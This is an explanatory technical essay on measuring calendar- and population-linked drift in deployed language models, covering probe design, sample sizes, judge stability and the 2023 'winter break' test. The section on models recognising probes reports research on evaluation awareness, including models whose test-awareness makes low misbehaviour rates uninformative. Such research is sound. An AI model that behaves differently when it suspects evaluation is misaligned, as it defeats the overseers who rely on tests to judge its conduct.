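# Detecting calendar-linked and population-linked behavioural drift in deployed language models

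## What drift linked to dates or users means, and how it can arise

Drift here means a change over time in how often a deployed language model shows a given behaviour, such as refusing a request or getting a sum wrong. Calendar-linked drift follows the hour, the weekday, the season, a holiday or a dated event. Population-linked drift follows a change in who uses the system or what they ask. The two overlap considerably, since a holiday also changes who uses the system. Drift matters because people test a model once and then rely on the result for months. For example, New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).

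In an invented example, a chatbot's operator draws a random sample of conversations every day and measures the share of answers that flatter the user, for instance by praising a weak business plan. The share stays at 8% throughout November but is 11% in the last week of December.

A chatbot's replies could become warmer around Christmas for several reasons. Its instructions include today's date, and the model may write more warmly when that date is close to Christmas. The users may have changed, with people writing family letters and New Year's resolutions replacing office workers. The provider may have released a retrained model under the same name. Or the model may be unchanged, but someone has changed the product around it or the machines that run it. These causes would all look the same on the operator's chart, but a fix for one would not work for another.

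### The model and what surrounds it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights, and using the model does not change them, so they are the same after a million questions about Christmas as before the first. The weights in service change only when the provider trains the model further and deploys the result. Memory features can make a model seem to learn from use because they store notes from earlier chats and add them to later input, which changes the text the model receives but not its weights. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that their prior conversations can carry over even to newer models.

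A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, usually named by date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

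Even a single snapshot will answer the same question differently from one time to the next. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws the next token at random, giving token i the probability

e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. If the scores of two tokens differ by 1, the favourite is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. There is a less deliberate source of variation too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests, because a server processes requests in batches whose other members affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may land on different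 chips. Flattery is therefore a rate, to be estimated from many answers. One gushing reply on 27 December is hardly evidence of anything.

The harness is the product code around the model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers). A date usually enters through the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for its consumer apps supplies information such as the current date at the start of every conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, shows how the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 does this. A few lines from the end, it has a placeholder for the current date and time within an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone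 from that later date.

Companies that build on the model through its API do not get this prompt, so the model has no date unless the company, a tool or a user supplies one. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has offered customers of its agent service an experimental setting, off by default, that periodically gives the model the current time.

Underneath everything is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and return its answers.

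### Where each explanation enters the observed rate

Sort the traffic into groups g, by type of user or type of request. Let w_g(t) be the share of traffic that group g contributes at time t, with the shares adding up to 1, and let r_g(t) be the rate of the behaviour within that group. The rate the operator observes is then

R(t) = Σ_g w_g(t) × r_g(t)

Suppose the chatbot gets two kinds of questions. Work questions make up 70% of November traffic and draw flattery 5% of the time. Personal questions make up the other 30% and draw it 15% of the time. The overall rate R is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. In late December the shares move to 40% and 60%, and R rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%, although the model treats each kind of question as it did before. Suppose instead that the shares stay at their November values and the rate for each kind of question rises by three points, to 8% and 18%.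 R is again 11%. R alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases, but an analyst who has the share and rate for each group can split the change into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates.

A change in the mix of users affects w, while the other explanations affect r. The formula holds for any grouping, but a coarse grouping can hide a shift in the mix within a group. For example, if "personal questions" shift from recipes towards wedding speeches in December, the rate within that group may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

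A context cue is anything in the input that signals the date, an event or the kind of user. The date itself is one such cue, and it could in principle affect r, because a model's output depends on its input and its training text comes from people who write differently at Christmas. Users offered this explanation in December 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to them to be putting in less effort. Experiments are needed to determine whether such an effect is large enough to notice. Users' own words also contain cues, which is one reason season and population are hard to separate.

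Retraining can change r in unintended ways, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that a change made for one task can alter behaviour on any other. Retraining also lets users influence r slowly. OpenAI says that user feedback plays an important role in its model updates, so if December's users reward flattery, a model released in spring could be more flattering for everybody. That would be a feedback loop, a process in which the model's outputs, or people's reactions to them, shape its later behaviour. With fixed weights, the loop can change behaviour only after an update, unless it runs through memory or through somebody editing the instructions.

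Developers change a model's instructions more often than its weights. Willison's record of Anthropic's published prompts includes two for Claude Haiku 4.5, the original from 15 October 2025 and a revision from 18 January 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, already lists the newer Opus 5.5, so the company was still rewriting the older model's instructions after its successor came out. In that prompt, Anthropic tells the model to use a warm tone and to be willing to push back, and an edit to either instruction could directly affect how much the model flatters users. Prompt changes can also go badly wrong. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

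Reasoning effort is a less obvious part of the harness. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan damaged the model deliberately and the model was small, so the numbers will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Still, an operator who turns reasoning down in a busy week to save money may change r without touching the weights.

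Changes to the serving stack can also alter a model's behaviour. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in two models released three days earlier, and the models' names did not change. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the parts that can change around fixed weights, and calls an infrastructure update the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may switch to lighter models at peak traffic. They do not document a case, but such switching would produce a daily cycle in r that did not depend on the model having information about the time.

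Facchini provides the best measurement of r changing while a customer holds everything else constant. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, asking it to decide on an investment in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, and the prompts were byte-identical across the two years. The advantage of founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and the nine effects under study differed as a set between the two years (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest correction for multiple testing, and the 2025 answers have no log of which model the provider returned. The study is therefore decent evidence that requesting a fixed snapshot does not guarantee constant behaviour, but weak evidence about any one bias. Facchini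 could not establish the cause from outside the provider.

Some causes of drift overlap. According to Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, a safeguard redirects certain queries meant for the company's Fable models to Opus 5, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The redirection depends on the topic, so if a new population arrives with many questions about cybersecurity, Opus 5 will answer more of the traffic, and a change in users will look like a change in the model.

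### Four shapes a change can take

Seasonality is a cycle that repeats over a fixed period, such as a day, a week or a year. An event effect happens once and fades, as when an exam season or a viral post brings in many users who soon leave. A gradual trend is a slow change in one direction. An abrupt shift is a sudden move from one level to another, and the time it happens is called a changepoint.

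The chatbot's rise from 8% to 11% could be any of these. A step on 20 December looks like a Christmas effect until January, when the rate stays up. The shape of the change gives some hint of its cause. A repointed alias or an edited prompt tends to produce a step. With the weights fixed and the product untouched, few things can move r gradually, so a slow rise or fall suggests a shift in the mix of users, memory building up, or a provider moving traffic to a new version in stages.

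A yearly cycle is the hardest pattern of drift to establish, because it requires data from at least two Decembers and models rarely remain available that long. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Most year-on-year comparisons will therefore be between different models.

### Who can see what

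The provider has the most complete view. It knows which model snapshot produced each response, what the system prompt contained, how the router behaved and when engineers changed the stack. It also sees the traffic of its own consumer apps, so it can estimate both w and r for those apps.

A business customer knows its own users and harness and can score its own conversations, but it mostly can't see the underlying model. It can log the model name returned with each answer and, where OpenAI supplies one, a code called the system fingerprint. OpenAI says this code identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration, and expects its infrastructure settings to change a few times a year. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that outputs may differ when the code changes. A customer who sees a new fingerprint can tell that something changed but not what, and the code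 also changes when customers alter their own request settings. Contracts are little help, since Facchini reviewed the terms of six firms and found none that guarantees a stable model. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems because it decides when anything changes.

An outside auditor has access to neither the logs nor the users, and must rely on a fixed probe, a question sent unchanged at regular intervals. The probe gives an estimate of r for questions the auditor wrote, but it can't be used to estimate w. Public documents provide little of the missing information. Abraham and Bucknall found that two of nine providers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to, and that none of the seven with a consumer chatbot discloses the dated snapshot behind it. Six of the nine have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read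 that way. Published prompts are also incomplete. According to a newer wording of Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions it does not publish.

Auditors can still detect many changes. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. It also requires log probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token), which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-6 Astra. When the team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

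## Choosing what to measure and how often

An outside auditor can only send questions, but an operator can also read what real users receive, and has to divide the monitoring budget between these two methods. A fixed probe is the same question sent each time, so any change in the answers must come from the weights, the serving stack or, if the probe passes through it, the harness, and not from the users. A live-traffic sample is a random sample of real conversations, scored for the behaviour of interest. It measures R, the rate at which users encounter the behaviour, and sorting the conversations by type of request also gives w, the share of each type.

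If a chatbot's flattery rate rises from 8% to 11% in late December, a sample of live traffic will show the rise but not why it happened. Splitting the sample by type of request may not reveal the cause, because requests grouped together can still differ in ways that affect flattery. If a set of fixed probes stays flat over the same weeks, the operator has good reason to look first for a change in the users. If the probes rise too, new users cannot be the whole explanation. Probes can also move while live traffic stays level, perhaps because the change affects something few users ask about. Probes cover only what their author thought of, so a set written in May probably won't include a letter to an estranged brother, which may be what people want help with in December.

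A probe sent directly to the API skips the product's system prompt and memory, so it will miss an edit to the system prompt. Sending the probe through the finished product tests everything a user is exposed to, but a change in the answers could then come from any layer. Using both routes for the same questions doubles the number of queries but makes the source of a change considerably easier to find.

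One compromise is to replay old conversations on the current model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. A monitoring model flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's replies (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Replay uses real requests and holds w at its historical values, so only r can change. But it can't reveal new kinds of request, and measuring behaviour this rare takes tens of thousands of conversations.

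### Which behaviours to track

Length, refusal, accuracy and flattery make a sensible starting set, and they differ a lot in how much judgement it takes to score them.

Response length can be measured without grading any answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task. When GPT-4 was asked whether a number was prime, its average response fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. A plot of length would have shown that something had changed before anyone graded an answer. Kaplan describes a similar signal for reasoning models that also needs no grading: how often the model uses up its token allowance before it answers. An unmodified model almost never did so, but after fine-tuning on correct medical advice it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions. Signals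 like these are good for detecting a change but nearly useless for working out what it means.

Refusal is fairly easy to score. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 went from answering 21% of a set of sensitive questions to 5%, and from answering 98% of opinion-survey questions to 22%. The drop on sensitive questions looks like better safety, but the drop on opinion questions may just make the model less helpful. A probe set therefore needs harmless requests as well as ones the model should refuse, so that the operator can tell a safer model from one that refuses everything.

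Measured accuracy can depend on how strictly the marking software reads the reply. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for programs with no surrounding text and submitted each reply unedited to an automatic checker. The replies passed 52% of the time in March and 10% in June. The June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code, and when the researchers removed them, its pass rate rose to 70%. A monitor should store both the raw and the stripped scores, because the June snapshot would break a customer's product that runs the raw reply but slightly improve one that strips the marks.

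Measuring flattery usually requires a judge, a second language model that reads and labels each reply. To rely less on the judge, evaluators can ask a question with a known answer, have a simulated user object to the correct reply, and count how often the model abandons it. Kaplan included questions of this kind in a preliminary run.

That run also shows the risk of combining everything into one score. A deliberately damaged model's overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour moved by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, even though its score for turning down unneeded power and resources dropped by about 18 points. An average can also hide changes within a single task. On US medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy slipped only from 86.6% to 82.4% in 2023, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. But tracking many behaviours separately produces more false alarms. An operator who tests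 four behaviours every week at the usual 5% significance level can expect about ten false alarms a year.

### The prime-number test

The best-known measurement of drift shows why probe design matters. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* presented as a complete reversal. But all 500 numbers were prime, so the test could not distinguish a change in the model's ability to identify primes from a change in its tendency to answer "yes".

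When every number in the test set is prime, accuracy is the share of questions to which the model replies "prime", so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. In most cases neither had done the divisions. The March snapshot would list every possible divisor and then give an answer without trying any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can alter. In their interpretation, GPT-4's default guess had changed from prime to composite, and people had mistaken this for a loss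 of ability.

The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. On a balanced set, a model that calls every number composite scores 50%, as should one that calls every number prime. The June figure therefore fits the criticism, but the March figure seems not to.

The choice of composites may be the explanation. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that called a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test but get every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way in March, but the revised paper quotes it dismissing 16450 because the number is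 even. The balanced test therefore confirms a large change in behaviour but can't establish how much ability to identify primes GPT-4 had in the first place.

A good probe set prevents a model from scoring well by using a shortcut, such as always answering "yes". It should include both easy and hard cases, and the correct answer should be "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. The monitor should log wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers separately. For example, if the probes ask whether a number is prime, and errors on primes rise sharply while errors on composites disappear, the model's default answer has changed from "yes" to "no".

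Chen and colleagues also checked how much the answers varied by chance, a precaution that many later studies lack. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June. When they ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Comparing two samples from the same unchanged model is a null test, and any difference it shows is noise.

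### Kaplan's calibrated probes

In work published in October 2026, Kaplan built a probe set around the null test. The basic unit is a stem, a question designed to bring out one disposition, such as whether the model would let its operator stop it. A separate model rewrote each stem in six ways. Thirty stems tested self-interest (whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require) and thirty tested acceptance of oversight, which makes 180 probes for each. Another 35 questions, without paraphrases, came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

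Every version of every model answered every probe twice. Across 40 versions, the signed difference between the two sets of self-interest answers averaged 0.6 points because rises and falls largely cancelled out, but a typical pair differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Without this null test, an operator might have looked for the cause of a 3-point rise that was only noise. The same unmodified model also gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different server instances. Two samples taken one after the other on one machine will therefore understate the noise in a monitor that runs for months, so it is better to repeat the null test on different days.

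Kaplan produced drift in known amounts by training two models on harmful medical advice: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Each training set contained 6,000 questions, and only the share paired with harmful answers (the dose) varied. Kaplan always compared the trained model with a version trained only on correct answers. This baseline matters because fine-tuning has side effects of its own. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on the harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

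The smallest shift that a probe set will detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The differences arise because yes-or-no answers vary least when nearly all are the same, and Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. But a model so near the top of the scale has almost no room to improve. For the 35 HarmBench questions, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so an operator relying on them could miss a doubling of harmful compliance from 13% to 26%.

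To find out where the noise came from, Kaplan had the judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, score the same replies twice. The judge accounted for between 2% and 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the tested models' own randomness for between 73% and 96%. More questions therefore helped more than a better judge would have. Even where the judge's share was 16%, removing its randomness would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, while doubling the number of questions shrinks it by 29%.

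At a 75% harmful dose, reasoning hid nearly all of this drift. Qwen's self-interest score was 1 point below the comparison version's with reasoning on and 30 points below it with reasoning off. In a further experiment, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning but only 5 points with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, even though that limit usually stopped the model before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan is less sure of that. At a 90% harmful dose, the drift was visible even with full reasoning.

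A monitor should send some of its probes with reasoning off, or as low as the provider allows, and log the setting with each answer. Reasoning can't always be switched off. OpenAI, for example, says it has no current plans to let customers do so in GPT-6 Astra.

The experiments did not involve dates or seasons, and the detectable shifts are specific to the questions and two models tested. An operator can use the same method but has to measure the precision for its own questions and models.

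### How many answers

For a behaviour that an operator scores as present or absent, there is a standard formula for the number of independent answers needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real change) at 80%. To detect a rise from 4% to 6%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0564 and the divisor is 0.0004, so n is about 1,860. Detecting the chatbot's rise from 8% to 11% takes about 1,500 answers in each period. An operator who scores 200 conversations a day would need just over a week of data on each side of the change. A single day's figure can be 4 points off by chance.

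Those answers have to be independent, and answers to paraphrases of one question are not. If each question has m paraphrases whose answers correlate at ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.3 it is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 1,860 answers become about 4,650, or 775 questions in six wordings each. Piling on more wordings soon stops helping. Thirty questions with six paraphrases are worth 72 independent answers under this formula, and thirty questions with a thousand paraphrases are worth just under 100.

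Paraphrases guard against a result that depends on one wording, and exact repeats are useful for null tests. But once an operator has a few of each, the rest of the budget should go to new questions.

The factor of 2.5 applies most directly to a monitor that draws a new set of questions in each period. If the monitor reuses the same questions, much of the difference in difficulty between them cancels out, and the factor depends on whether the changes are correlated. In Kaplan's paired comparisons, the factor ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. It was lowest where the model had barely changed and highest where the drift was largest, presumably because heavy drift affects some questions much more than others. Planning for 2.5 is therefore rather cautious for detecting a small shift.

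Live traffic has a similar problem because one person's conversations resemble each other. A sample in which a few heavy users supply half the conversations contains much less information than its size suggests. Drawing one conversation per user in each period avoids this, but it measures the rate for a typical user, so the operator has to weight the results by usage to recover R.

### When to sample

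A probe that runs every Monday at nine can't measure behaviour at weekends or at night. If it slips to a Saturday one week, a weekly cycle could look like a sudden change. Spreading the same number of questions over all 168 hours of the week avoids both problems. The 4,650 answers in the example come to about 28 an hour. A single monthly batch of 20,000 would be very precise, but it would only measure behaviour on one afternoon.

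The order of the questions should be random. If the hardest question always went out at three in the morning, the model would seem to get worse at night. Comparison periods should also be whole weeks. Ten days beginning on a Friday contain four weekend days, or 40% instead of the usual 29%, and that alone could shift the average if results differ on weekends.

For live traffic, a plain random sample follows the volume of use and gives R directly, but it may include very few conversations from the small hours. An operator who wants to compare hours can take an equal number of conversations from each and weight them by traffic afterwards. Storing both universal time and the user's local time helps, because servers and users can have different daily rhythms and many countries change their clocks twice a year.

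Where a provider exposes log probabilities, tracking them takes few resources and can reveal abrupt changes between rounds of probes, though it doesn't show which behaviour has changed.

### Keeping the judge still

Judge drift is a change in how the judge labels replies. If the judge becomes stricter about flattery, the chart looks the same as if the chatbot had become more flattering. OpenAI cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

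The operator should therefore freeze the judge, along with its instructions and settings. A dated snapshot is better than an alias, but given Facchini's audit, an open-weight model on the operator's own machine seems safer still. With every new batch, the judge should also rescore a few hundred old, hand-labelled replies. If its labels for those replies change, the judge has changed. Kaplan's judge gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label on a second pass, which is a reasonable benchmark for a steady judge. Keeping every reply also lets the operator replace a judge, since the old and new ones can both score the same months of stored replies.

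Kaplan argues that a judge for measuring drift need not be more capable than the model under test, because its errors are the same before and after and cancel in the comparison. This is mostly right, since a constant judge won't show drift where there is none, but it will usually understate real drift. If the true rate of flattering replies is r, and the judge catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is s × r + f × (1 − r). A true change in r is therefore multiplied by (s − f). Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7.

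Seasons are a harder case because s and f may not stay constant. Replies in December may contain more good wishes and exclamation marks than replies in May, and a judge might mistake these for flattery. Neither freezing the judge nor rescoring old replies from May would reveal this, so the hand-labelled set needs replies from December as well.

### When the model recognises the probe

A model that recognises a fixed probe as a test may answer it differently than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

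Recent system cards also describe models recognising that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated hacking challenges, Astra's reasoning often discussed whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

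Written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often a model is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic says in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and that the model does not always verbalise it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models and could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them.

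In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition can diverge substantially. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This suggests that an obvious or misleading purpose harms a probe more than an artificial style does.

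Kaplan's results are mildly reassuring. Two judge models rated the probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Talk of being tested was most common, at 75% of probes, in a condition that produced no drift. However, the models tested were small and had no evident reason to hide anything.

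A model's recognition of probes as tests interferes less with detecting drift when the rate of recognition is steady than when it changes. If a model treats the probes as tests in both May and December, a change that affects all its answers should still show. But if a new snapshot recognises more of the probes than the old one did, the probe results can jump although nothing has changed for users, or stay flat while real behaviour gets worse. Where the model's reasoning is visible, the share of probes on which it mentions a test is worth plotting separately.

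Probes made from real requests, with personal details removed, should be harder to recognise, but models can still sometimes recognise them. In OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original conversations. Other models had written many of those originals, so OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a model had to pick the real conversation out of a pair. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. The older turns in a replayed conversation may also make it seem like a test. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and that rewriting up to nine of the final messages did not remove the effect.

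The live sample is the best safeguard because nobody wrote it as a test. An operator can select the real conversations that most resemble the probes and compare the two series after every model update. If the two series moved together before the update but diverge after it, the probes may no longer reflect the behaviour users get.

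## Testing whether the date in the prompt changes the answer

If a chatbot flatters its users more in late December, the date in its system prompt is one of the easier possible causes to check. In May, an operator can ask the same questions with a May date and a December date in the prompt, keep the weights the same, and compare the answers. The best-known test of this kind dates from December 2023, when many people thought that GPT-4 had become lazy.

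### The winter break hypothesis

According to BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the complaints began after OpenAI's developer event on 6 November 2023. Users reported shorter and less detailed code, and some found that ChatGPT explained how to do a task instead of doing it. In December OpenAI acknowledged the complaints. It said the change was not intentional and that it had not updated the model since 11 November, CIO Dive reported. It also said only a subset of prompts might be affected, which would make the problem hard to find and fix.

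According to Science Times (2023), a ChatGPT user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. This became known as the winter break hypothesis. It fits the timing badly, since the complaints of laziness started in early November, and an update on 11 November is a more obvious possible cause. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, but the hypothesis would also predict an improvement after December.

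On 11 December Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, published a direct test, which Willison (2023) quotes in full. Lynch used the API to send GPT-4 Turbo a single coding task, which asked it to implement a machine learning task without the usual software libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and the other as December. Lynch collected 477 answers with each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

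Lynch's post gives the answer lengths without a unit. BestHub reports them in characters, while Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reports them in tokens. The unit must be characters, because GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in one reply and so could not have averaged 4,298. The December answers were therefore 212 characters shorter on average, or about 5%.

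### What the failed replications show

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that response lengths are not normally distributed, which would make Lynch's t-test invalid. Arawjo used a test suited to non-normal data and found no significant difference, according to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023). CIO Dive mentions other users who had trouble reproducing the effect, and TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions one who succeeded. None of the three articles gives a sample size for these attempts, and van der Watt does not name Arawjo's test. This makes the failures hard to interpret, because a small replication would probably have failed even if Lynch was right.

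Lynch's figures are enough to calculate how likely that was. The p-value corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.2. With n answers per date, the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations, is

d = t × √(2/n) = 5.2 × √(2/477) ≈ 0.337

or about a third of a standard deviation. One standard deviation must have been about 212 / 0.337 ≈ 630 characters. A replication with n answers per date would detect an effect of size d, at the 5% significance level, with a probability of about

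Φ(d × √(n/2) − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table assumes that the true effect was half as large as Lynch's, because people are more likely to post a surprising result when chance has exaggerated it.

| Answers per date | Chance of detecting Lynch's effect | Chance if the true effect was half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 8% |
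| 50 | 38% | 13% |
| 100 | 66% | 22% |
| 200 | 92% | 39% |

A test with 50 answers per date would more likely than not have missed the effect. A null result with 200 answers per date would be decent evidence against an effect as large as Lynch's, but not against an effect half that size.

### One prompt is a bigger problem than skewed lengths

Arawjo's objection about the distribution is correct but makes little difference here. A t-test does not need normally distributed lengths if the average of each sample is close to normal, and an average of 477 answers usually is. A few enormous replies could make that average non-normal, but they would also have pushed the standard deviation well above the observed 630 characters, which is only 15% of the mean. The Mann–Whitney test, a common choice for skewed data, would be very unlikely to show no difference on the same answers, given such a low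 p-value.

Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4's snapshots in 2023, told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed, but that the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Chance in the sampling is very unlikely to explain the effect in Lynch's 477 answers, but they were all answers to one prompt, and the hypothesis was about GPT-4's work in general.

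Suppose that a test uses m prompts and collects k answers to each prompt at each date. Let σ be the standard deviation among repeated answers to the same prompt, and let τ be the standard deviation of the date's true effect from one prompt to another. The standard error of the average effect is then

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/k) / m]

Lynch used one prompt (m = 1) and 477 answers per date (k = 477), with σ ≈ 630 characters. If the date affected all prompts equally, τ would be zero and the standard error would be 41 characters, so a gap of 212 characters would be very convincing. But if τ were 200 characters, the standard error would be 204, and picking a prompt at random would be expected to produce a gap of about that size. More answers to the same prompt would not help, because the τ² term shrinks only as m grows. With 477 different prompts, each answered once per date, the standard error would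 be 42 characters. That test would take as many requests as Lynch's, and its result would apply to the whole range of prompts.

Lynch also had no control for irrelevant changes to the prompt. Any edit to a system prompt can alter the answers, so a difference between the May and December answers does not show that the season caused it. Lynch does not say whether the two sets of requests were sent over the same period. If one set finished before the other began, a change on OpenAI's servers between them could have produced the difference.

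### Experiments with many prompts

Later experiments found that the date does change answers, but without an obvious seasonal pattern. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) put every date of 2024 into the system prompts of nine open models and ran them on six standard test sets whose correct answers do not depend on the date. On multiple-choice questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On maths word problems, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long solution, the gap averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.

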